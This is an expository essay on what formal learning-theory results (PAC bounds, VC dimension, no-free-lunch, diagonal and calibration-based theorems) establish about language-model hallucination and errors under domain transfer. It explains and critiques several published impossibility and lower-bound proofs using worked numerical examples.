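# What formal guarantees for learning systems establish about hallucination and errors under domain transfer

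## What does a guarantee about a learning system say?

A learning system is a program that derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters, image classifiers and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are all learning systems. Nobody can test such a system on every input it will meet, so learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, uses theorems instead. A typical theorem limits how often the system errs, given certain assumptions about where the examples come from.

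People cite these theorems in two debates. One is about hallucination, the production of plausible false statements by language models, which some theorems supposedly show cannot be eliminated. The other is about transfer, where a model learns from one body of data, the source domain, and is used on another, the target domain. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and people cite theorems as assurance that the model will remain accurate despite it. Both uses depend on details of the theorems that people rarely mention when they cite them.

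### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. It works one word at a time: given the words so far, it gives a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).

If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and gives a full stop probability 0.8 after that, the completion "Paris." has probability 0.72. To write, the program draws a next word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often fragments of words. The difference is unimportant for the analysis by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

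Training has two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by fitting p̂ to a distribution p of real text. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x), which grows when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. Post-training then changes the base model's answers, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The MIT lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) list reducing hallucinations among the main goals of post-training. Because post-training has aims other than fitting p, a theorem that relies on a good fit to p may hold for the base model but fail for the chatbot built from it.

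Calibration measures one aspect of that fit. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. The hallucination theorems require much less. They consider the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above a chosen threshold. The gap between the set's total probability under the model and its total probability under p is δ, and the model is calibrated at that threshold if δ = 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all texts has learned nothing about language, but it meets this condition at every threshold. Either every text passes the threshold and both totals are 1, or none does and both are 0.

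### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Researchers have not settled on this everyday sense. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of those papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

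Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare an answer with the world, the prompt, or the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Those answers conflict with the prompt, so they are intrinsic hallucinations. They also asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The prompt doesn't contain the birthday, so these were extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination more narrowly, by reference to the training data.

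An output can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A chatbot that summarises an article and repeats a mistake in it is faithful to its source but wrong about the world. If it silently corrects the mistake, it is right about the world but unfaithful to the source. A model whose training data end before an election that replaces an officeholder will still name the old one afterwards, an answer that its data fully support but that is no longer true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats every definition as a comparison with some reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a source text, which an evaluation then has to name. It also helps to identify the reference world when reading a theorem.

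Theorems need a definition of hallucination that a proof can use, and it may be far from any of these definitions. In a framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, a fact is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later split all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, and proved their results for any such split. Putting the false statements into E gives a theorem about falsehood, but the theorem doesn't determine which statements are false.

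### PAC learnability

The oldest guarantees concern a simpler object than a language model: a rule that answers yes or no, such as "this message is spam". Let H be a family of such rules. A learner receives m labelled examples and picks a rule from H. Two numbers describe success. The error tolerance ε is the largest acceptable share of mistakes on fresh inputs, and δ′ is the allowed chance that the examples happen to mislead the learner. (The prime keeps it apart from the calibration gap δ.)

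H is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some learning method, given m independent examples, produces a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ′. The number m can depend only on ε and δ′, and the same method and m must work for every distribution of inputs and every labelling that some rule in H gets completely right. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984.

For a finite family the proof takes a few lines, and the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, gives it in full. The learner picks any rule that fits all m examples, and one must exist because some rule in H is perfect. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all m correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| bad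 rules. The chance that even one of them survives all the examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), and this falls to δ′ or lower once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ′)).

For a family of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, as many as 100 bits can describe, with ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ′) is about 3.0. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 7,230 examples. This is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ because the size of the family enters the formula only through its logarithm. Doubling the family adds about 69 examples, while halving ε doubles the total. Very rich families still require many examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the family of all predictors that fit into a C++ program of a billion bits, for which the same formula gives about 69 billion examples.

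Without the assumption that H contains a perfect rule, the corresponding textbook bound rises to 2 ln(2|H|/δ′)/ε², or about 1.46 million examples for the same numbers. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only keeps the learner's error within ε of the lowest error of any rule in H, and that error may be high.

The proof is valid only if the source and target domains have the same distribution, because of one step. A bad rule errs on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it will meet in use, and the proof uses the same figure for its chance of failing on each training example. Suppose a spam filter is trained on English mail and then used on Portuguese mail. A rule that is right about every English message and wrong about every Portuguese one has zero error in the source domain and total error in the target domain, and no amount of English mail would rule it out. Bounds for a changed domain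 exist, but each needs a further assumption about how the two domains are related.

### VC dimension

Counting rules does not work for infinite families, and many useful families are infinite. One example is the family of rules "a day is cold if the temperature is below a", with one rule for each number a. Any single temperature can be labeled "cold" or "not cold", depending on a. But for two temperatures, say 5° and 15°, no choice of a makes the warmer day cold and the cooler one not. The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, so this family has VC dimension 1. Learning takes few examples here; 369 are enough when ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.05.

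A table of birthdays is the opposite case. Each rule is a complete table that assigns one correct date to each of N people, and the inputs are claims such as "this person's birthday is 1 March". Given one claim about each person, some table makes any chosen subset of the claims true and the rest false, so the VC dimension is at least N. It is no higher, because two dates for the same person cannot both be right. Knowing Einstein's birthday does not help predict Marie Curie's. In grammar, a few regularities cover an enormous number of sentences, and Horokh and Rizzo note that it has a more succinct description and a lower VC dimension.

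VC dimension gives both a lower and an upper bound on the number of examples needed. If it equals d, then learning to error ε takes at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ′))/ε examples, and a constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ′))/ε is enough. A family with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. For the table with a million people, a related result in the textbook shows that for any learner given 500,000 examples, there is a distribution of claims on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more. But that distribution is chosen to be hard for the learner. If almost every question concerned a thousand celebrities, far fewer examples would be enough.

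VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters. The two agree in many simple families, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family with a single parameter, built from a sine wave, whose VC dimension is infinite.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every problem without restricting H. The textbook's version covers any learner for yes/no problems and any number of examples m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner and m, there is a problem that some rule solves without error, but on which the learner, after m examples, has error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

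The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, so a learner given m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. Fix one unseen input and sort all possible labellings into pairs that differ only there. The learner sees the same examples under both labellings in a pair and gives the same answer for that input, so it is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error is one half on unseen inputs and at least a quarter overall, so at least one labelling must give an overall error of at least a quarter.

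David Wolpert's original version of the no-free-lunch theorem is about a method's average error over all possible histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction method is right every day in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in three others, and wrong every day in the remaining one, so its average error is one half.

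The No Free Lunch theorem implies that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Wolpert concluded more broadly that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which would make picking the model that does worst on held-out data as well justified as picking the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every possible history the same weight, that nobody has offered a good reason for this weighting, and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Their objection seems right, because if all eight histories are equally likely, Monday's and Tuesday's oatmeal hold no information about Wednesday's. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which performance depends on how well the learner matches the distribution of problems it faces. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem,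 Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), neural networks seem to match well because the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to do badly on any particular subject.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and impossibility

An upper bound limits how large the error can be, or how many examples are needed, under stated assumptions. The formula for finite families is an upper bound, and only this type of guarantee can reassure anyone that errors will be limited. An upper bound can also be true but uninformative, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 140%, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

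A lower bound gives a value that the error rate cannot fall below. The best-known one on hallucination relates a base model's error rate to the singleton rate, roughly the share of training facts that occur only once. An impossibility theorem shows that no system of a given kind can reach a given goal. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a universal learner. Impossibility theorems often don't give an error rate. "No model is free of error" is compatible with one error in ten answers and with one in a trillion, and only a numerical lower bound can distinguish the two.

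The order of "for every" and "there exists" also changes what a theorem establishes. If a table holds a million birthdays, "for every table there exists a person whom it omits" is true, since the world has billions of people, but "there exists a person whom every table omits" is false, because anyone can print a table that includes that person. The no-free-lunch theorem has the first form. The hard problem depends on the learner, and a different learner solves it. "For every model there exists a question that it answers wrongly" also has the first form, so a second model, or a search engine, could still answer that question correctly. This is a worst-case result, and the question may be one that nobody would ever ask.

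### Three questions to ask of any theorem

A guarantee depends on what it assumes about the data. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and that prompts in training dialogues and later use come from the same distribution, which they call unrealistic. They expect more hallucination when the text is flawed and more errors when the prompts differ, so these idealisations strengthen their lower bound. The same assumptions would weaken an upper bound, because the guarantee would not hold for anyone with messier data.

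Guarantees differ in which inputs they count errors over. PAC bounds average errors over the source domain, while a user cares about the target domain. Some theorems concern the worst input. In the Kalai–Vempala framework, as *Innovation* presents it, a model hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to non-facts, so a model that gives one false sentence a probability of one in a trillion counts as hallucinating.

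The meaning of a guarantee depends on whether the model may abstain. A program that says "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and Horokh and Rizzo list it among the models with zero hallucination error. Its coverage, the share of questions that it answers, is also zero. The PAC bounds above require a yes or no answer for every input. The 2024 framework did not include abstention, but the 2026 paper counts it as a valid response. A theorem that forbids abstention does not directly apply to a chatbot that can decline to answer. If a theorem allows abstention, an error rate means little without the coverage.

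## Do impossibility theorems show that every language model must hallucinate?

The claim that language models must hallucinate has reached the general press. Jones (2025) used the headline *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped* for a *Nature* article on the tricks that developers use against invented answers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, cite that headline as an example of how the public has taken up a group of impossibility theorems. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the claim just as strongly in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, where they write that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

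Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that never hallucinates is easy to build. It answers questions stored in a database, such as one about the chemical symbol for gold, calculates well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. It counts as a language model in Kalai and colleagues' theorems because it assigns probabilities to texts, though it must be badly calibrated. It can answer far fewer questions than a chatbot, but one such program is enough to refute the claim that every language model must hallucinate. The impossibility theorems must therefore either use a different definition of hallucination or depend on a premise that this program does not meet.

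### Hallucination as a mismatch with a function

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best-known theorems. It treats a trained language model as a computable function h, a program that accepts any string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. A second computable function, f, represents the truth and gives exactly one correct answer f(s) to each prompt s. The model is wrong about s whenever h(s) differs from f(s).

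Training supplies pairs (s, f(s)), each a prompt and its correct output, one at a time and without limit. The model enters a new state after each pair, and it hallucinates with respect to f if every one of these states is wrong about at least one prompt. Xu and colleagues ask whether some fixed training procedure could, for any f, reach an error-free state after finitely many examples.

The definition does not depend on what the strings mean. If f maps a question about sharks to "Fish.", then "A fish." and "I don't know" both count as errors. The function f can be any computable function, even one that contradicts arithmetic, and the proof uses this generality.

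### The diagonal construction

Georg Cantor invented the diagonal argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small version uses three models, A, B and C, and three prompts. The bottom row is the ground truth f, which adds one to each answer on the diagonal (in bold).

| | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 3 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | **4** | 7 |
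| Model C | 2 | 5 | **6** |
| Ground truth f | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The function f differs from A on the first prompt, from B on the second and from C on the third, so all three models hallucinate. A model may still agree with f on other prompts by chance, as B does on the third and C on the second. Model A gets every sum right but disagrees with f on every prompt. The construction defines f to contradict the models, without regard to arithmetic.

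Theorem 1 extends the table to any set of models that some program can list one after another. Each model has infinitely many training states, so Xu and colleagues first arrange the states in a grid, with one row per model, and merge them into a single list by moving along the diagonals. They pair the first state with the first prompt, the second with the second, and so on. For each prompt, f gives a string other than the paired state's answer, so every state of every listed model is wrong on at least one prompt. A program can compute f by running the paired state and changing its answer, so f is a legitimate ground truth. One such list contains all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the prompt's length, and Xu and colleagues place every existing language model in this class.

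A single wrong answer per model might be negligible, so Theorem 2 requires f's answer to the k-th prompt to differ from the answers of all the first k states. In the table, f can still answer 3 and 5 to the first two prompts, but it can no longer answer 7 to the third, because B gives that answer. It could answer 8 instead. A is then wrong about every prompt, B about every prompt from the second onwards, and C from the third. Some answer always remains for f, because k states rule out at most k strings.

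Theorem 3 applies both results to a list that contains only one model and its training states. For every computable model there is a computable f such that each of the model's states is wrong about infinitely many prompts. This includes a model that drafts, reviews and corrects its answers, and a committee of several models, because each is still one computable function from prompts to answers.

### From the formal world to the real one

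Like the no-free-lunch theorem, all three theorems have the form "for every model there exists a truth", and the truth depends on the models. Because f is computable, some program gets it right on every input. For example, a program that adds one to every sum matches the bottom row of the table.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, on the ground that their formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in the paper. The proof establishes that some function defeats the model, and a world in which 1 + 1 is 3 would supply one. It gives no reason to think that the facts people ask chatbots about form such a function. The theorems do rule out a training method that would reach perfection whatever the truth turned out to be, but nobody needs a chatbot to be right in every conceivable world. (The paper also names some problems in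 logic and mathematics with a fixed truth that are too hard for models with limited computing time, and those claims do not depend on a purpose-built f.)

Whether the database program hallucinates depends on the definition. Theorem 3 applies to it because any string that differs from f(s) is a hallucination under the theorem's definition, including "I don't know". Xu and colleagues add in a side note that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". For the database program, that could be a world where f gives an answer other than 11 to "3 + 8".

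They also limit their practical conclusion to models that learn only from input–output pairs and serve as general problem solvers, a restriction that people who cite the result tend to omit. A model with a search engine or a knowledge base receives information about f by another route, and they call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to it, though they leave open how well this remedy scales. The exception arises because the proof fixes the model before choosing f. A frozen database would be part of the model, so the proof could still choose an f that contradicts it. This is no longer possible if the outside source reflects f itself, as an up-to-date reference work reflects the world.

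Two more of the paper's stated limits matter for everyday hallucination. First, the theorems do not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. A wrong birthday is one such error, since any finite table of birthdays is trivially computable. Second, truth in the framework is deterministic, which the paper says gives "little insights from the probabilistic perspectives". A user therefore cannot learn from the theorems how often to expect a wrong answer.

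### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

Suzuki and colleagues start from that last gap. They define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a prompt drawn at random from a probability distribution. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they allow a prompt to have several acceptable answers.

An infinite set of prompts can have a very small total probability. For example, if prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a model that is wrong about every prompt after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many prompts, but their total probability is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

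Suzuki and colleagues construct a single assignment of acceptable answers and prove that every computable model errs on it infinitely often. No program can compute correct answers for this assignment, since such a program would itself be a model without errors. They also prove that a learner they describe can bring its hallucination probability below any chosen level if it receives enough correct examples. This holds for every assignment of acceptable answers, including the first one, and for every distribution of prompts.

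The learner memorises each training prompt with its answer, repeats that answer when the prompt recurs, and returns an empty string for any new prompt. This is enough if the goal is a hallucination probability below ε.

1. Very long prompts are rare. For some length n, all the prompts longer than n have a total probability below ε/2.
2. Only finitely many prompts, say k, have length n or less. Set aside the least likely of them, as many as fit within another ε/2.
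3. Each remaining prompt has a probability of at least ε/(2k). The chance that it is missing from all m training examples is therefore at most (1 − ε/(2k))ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε/(2k)).
4. There are at most k such prompts, so the chance that the data lack even one of them is at most k·e^(−mε/(2k)). This goes to zero as m grows.

Once the data contain all the remaining prompts, the learner can fail only on the long prompts and the ones set aside, whose total probability is below ε. The last step adds up small probabilities, as in the PAC proof for finite families.

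The rote learner could not be used in practice, because it needs too many examples. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹¹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵, strings of eleven characters, the length of "what is dna", and the proof's bound on the number of examples is larger still. Suzuki and colleagues use the learner only to show that making infinitely many errors does not imply a high error rate. If it did, no learner in the same setting could drive the rate towards zero, but the rote learner does.

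They also prove that no learner can avoid this exponential data requirement in a setting this general. They take this as a reason to look for assumptions about natural language, which has patterns that a better learner can exploit. They deny that practical models need this much data.

The positive theorem has two further premises. First, every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this a strong assumption, although they say the argument essentially still holds if the most frequent answer to each prompt is acceptable. Second, the prompts in use must come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so the theorem gives no assurance about a target domain that differs from the source domain, where a prompt rare enough to ignore in training might be the most common one.

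How much errors of very low probability matter depends on the application. Suzuki and colleagues compare them to the small chance of losing information that Claude Shannon's source coding theorem permits in data compression, which engineers treat as negligible. They conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument is irrelevant. They are right about the diagonal argument, but collecting enough data may be impossible, and the resulting errors may be just as unavoidable for the people who build and use the model.

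*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) raises another objection to the diagonal theorems. (Bowen Xu did not help prove those theorems.) Real prompts and answers have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a training set could in theory contain them all. This is a fair objection to the claim of "infinitely many errors", but a model that learned this way would be the rote learner again, which needs impossible quantities of data.

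### What changes when a model may abstain

Some impossibility results use a fixed set of correct answers that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues apply his result to a language model that must answer yes or no. If the model were wrong in only finitely many cases, a program could solve the halting problem by looking up the correct answers to those cases in a table and using the model for the rest. The model must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

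The impossibility result here depends on requiring the system to answer. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) drops that requirement. A hallucination is now a wrong "yes" or "no", and abstention never counts as one. A system is sound if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every question in the set. Imamura then asks how much a sound system can cover.

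Imamura's example is a formal theory of arithmetic, T, whose proofs a computer can check. A sentence is provable if T proves it and refutable if T proves its negation. If T is consistent, no sentence is both, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some sentences are neither. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and abstain on at least some of the others. If one could, the sentences it answered "yes" to would form a separator, which is a set that contains all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones. By a classical theorem of logic, no program that always stops can compute a separator for these two sets.

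The standard proof assumes that the program exists, then uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "the program does not answer yes to G".

- If the program answers "yes" to G, then T can confirm this by retracing the finite computation. So T refutes G, and the program should have answered "no".
- If the program answers "no" or abstains, T can confirm that as well. So T proves G, and the program should have answered "yes".

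Any program that always stops therefore fails on some sentence that T settles. A sound program can fail only by abstaining. It must abstain on infinitely many settled sentences, because if it abstained on only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would remove every failure.

A program can go through all the proofs in T one by one and answer as soon as it finds a proof of a given sentence or of its negation. It will eventually answer correctly for every sentence that T settles, but it will run forever on the others. If the programmer makes it answer "I don't know" after an hour, it will always stop, but it will also give up on sentences that T settles if the proof takes more than an hour to find.

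The limit does not hold for every subject. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning that some program correctly settles every sentence in it. Imamura notes that this does not establish whether a deployed language model will do so. The theorem also does not estimate hallucination rates. Suzuki and colleagues' point applies here too, since the infinitely many sentences on which a sound program must abstain may be ones that almost nobody asks about. The theorem does not rule out the database program with its calculator, which is sound and covers a small, decidable set of questions.

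### A conflict among a model's components

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, derives a different impossibility from economics. The paper models the production of an answer as an auction among a model's components, such as attention heads, the parts of a network that pick out relevant earlier words. Each component has some private knowledge, reports it, and attaches a value to each possible answer. A rule then selects the answer and assigns every component a payment, positive or negative. Karpowicz asks for four properties:

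- Truthfulness: an honest report is each component's best choice, whatever the others report.
- Conservation: the payments add up to zero. The intended meaning is that no information comes from nowhere.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge is worse off for taking part.
- Optimality: the rule selects the answer with the highest total value, after subtracting a cost for departing from the truth.

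The theorem is that no rule has all four properties when the components contest a relevant fact. Components contest a fact, roughly, when they all hold it, so that one component's report changes the value of the others' reports.

Economists showed in the 1970s that truthfulness and optimality together determine the payments, except for an extra amount for each component that depends only on the other components' reports. For the payments to balance, these extra amounts must add up to a certain total. Suppose that two components hold the same fact, worth 1 to the answer. In the simplest version of the model, the required total is 0 if neither reports the fact and 1 if one or both do, since a second report adds nothing. But each component's report affects only the other's extra amount, so the effects of the two reports add. Each report on its own must raise the total by 1, so together they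 raise it by 2 instead of the required 1, and the payments cannot balance. If the components held two different facts, each worth 1, the required total would be 2 and this conflict would not arise.

So the proof relies on the contested fact and the demand for balanced payments. Karpowicz acknowledges that it never uses participation. It does need the strict form of truthfulness, since payments can balance if honesty only has to be the best choice on average. The conflict also disappears if some available answer can express all the relevant truth.

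The paper redefines hallucination as confidence in excess of what the components supplied, and states that the output may still be correct. It offers no evidence that the parts of a real network receive payments that ought to sum to zero, and only proposes attention as a possible counterpart. Judged by its premises, the theorem is a result about accounting rules and sets no lower limit on how often a language model produces false statements.

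The paper's second theorem instead concerns components that supply probabilities for the next word. If two components give the word that actually follows probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The average of their separate losses is about 1.20. Karpowicz interprets the difference as confidence created by the averaging. But this gap appears for the word that actually follows, so it can't indicate falsehood. A third theorem establishes a similar gap inside a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The size of that gap depends on how the analyst divides the network into components, even though the output stays the same.

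### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal proofs but accepts their conclusion for another reason. A learner has finite experience, while an open world has unlimited time, space and tasks, so the future need not resemble the past. David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience. In a well-known example adapted from Bertrand Russell's chicken, a turkey is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered. Xu also cites the no-free-lunch theorem in support.

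Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts facts in its own training data, and further training can correct this. In the second, which Xu considers inevitable, it extends a pattern to new cases where the pattern fails. A second model added to detect such errors would have the same problem, since it must also judge cases unlike those it learned from. Xu classifies errors that arise because the world has changed, such as naming a former capital, as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. This exclusion is awkward for an argument about an unpredictable future, because the turkey's mistake could be classified as either.

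The argument depends on the premise that past regularities may fail, which is too weak to support the conclusion. It rules out any guarantee that a generalisation will hold, but doesn't show that a given generalisation will fail, let alone how often. A learner might make no mistakes if its world happened to stay regular, although it could never be certain of this in advance.

The argument also requires the system to answer unfamiliar questions, since a system that abstains on all of them makes no false generalisations. Bowen Xu accepts abstention for problems that are unsolvable or need too many resources to solve, but not for ordinary questions. He argues that a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x*2=x+x" should not reply "I don't know" when asked for 1*2. That is reasonable, but the example does not support the argument, because the answer follows from the two stated facts by substitution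 and does not depend on assuming that the future will resemble the past. In harder cases, where the answer does not follow from anything the system has learned, the open-world premise still allows the system to abstain.

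## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A program can predict text well and still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people write such posts. But a program that composes them by picking a plausible person, dish, restaurant and day will almost always write something false. Pretraining optimises a base model's predictions, but the model writes by sampling from them.

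The theorems in this section derive a minimum error rate from that observation. Unlike the diagonal arguments, they quantify the error and don't require a ground truth constructed to make the model fail. However, a badly calibrated model can have an error rate below this minimum.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala make the setting as favourable to the model as they can. Every training document is true and contains at most one "factoid", a piece of information that could be true or false. The world never changes, and there are no prompts that could mislead the model.

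The facts, however, are arbitrary, in the sense that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone infer the others. Formally, false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, and once the training data are known, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. (Kalai and Vempala also prove versions in which these values may differ by a bounded factor.)

Suppose that 20% of the facts stated in future documents are missing from the training data. This share is called the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give a total probability of at least roughly 20% to factual claims that are absent from its training data. Nearly all of these claims are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

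Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the singleton rate estimates it. (Kalai and Vempala call this the "monofact" rate.) With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300|F|/|H| − 7/√n,

where |F| is the number of facts, |H| the number of false factoids and n the number of documents. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities, average the true frequencies within each group, and compare the averages with the model's probabilities. This is a stricter test than δ, which uses a single threshold.

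*Innovation* defines a model's innovation rate as the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. If at most one unseen statement in a million can be true, and all are equally likely to be true, then on average at least 99.9999% of that probability goes to falsehoods. This result follows from the assumption about unseen statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration only forces the model to make new statements. The assumption is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a rule separates new truths from new falsehoods.

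### Generating text and recognising valid text

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result that doesn't assume arbitrary facts. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training distribution p assigns no probability to E, but the base model p̂ may assign it some. The model's error rate is that probability, err = p̂(E).

They then define a classification problem, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label a text as valid or not. With probability 1/2, the text is drawn from p, which produces only valid texts. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly from the set of errors E. So a valid text x has probability D(x) = p(x)/2, and each error has probability 1/(2|E|).

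Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It accepts a text if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be its misclassification rate. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof separates accepted texts, T (for "top"), from rejected texts, B (for "bottom"). The calibration gap δ is the difference between p̂(T) and p(T), which equals the difference between p̂(B) and p(B) because each distribution sums to 1.

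1. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake: it accepts errors and it rejects valid texts.
2. An accepted error contributes 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. It contributes more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, since the model gave it more than that probability. So the errors in T add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
3. The rejected valid texts contribute p(B)/2 to the misclassification rate, because p gives probability only to valid texts. Twice this is p(B).
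4. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.
5. Adding the errors in T and B gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the valid texts are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common in p, and the errors are the 364,000 wrong dates. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so each of those texts gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including the other 200 true birthdays, so its misclassification rate is 0.1. Both p and p̂ give the accepted texts a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error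 rate of 0.2 − 1/364, or about 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

A second version of the theorem covers prompts. It replaces |V| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| with the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. Both versions hold regardless of how the model works internally and whether it generates text one word at a time.

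### Why pretraining makes δ small

The loss that pretraining minimises, the average of −log p̂(x), is called cross-entropy. Horokh and Rizzo work through the reason that minimising it pushes δ towards zero. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by 1 + α, then divide all probabilities by 1 + α p̂(T) so that they still add up to 1. The loss changes by

ln(1 + α p̂(T)) − p(T) ln(1 + α).

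At α = 0, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. For instance, if p̂(T) is 0.70 and p(T) is 0.80, raising the weight of T by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.009. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, provided that its model family includes the adjusted models.

This argument averages the loss over the whole distribution p, but real training uses only a finite sample. A network that fitted its sample perfectly would repeat it word for word, and its δ would not be small. So the argument applies to models that also predict text outside the training sample well.

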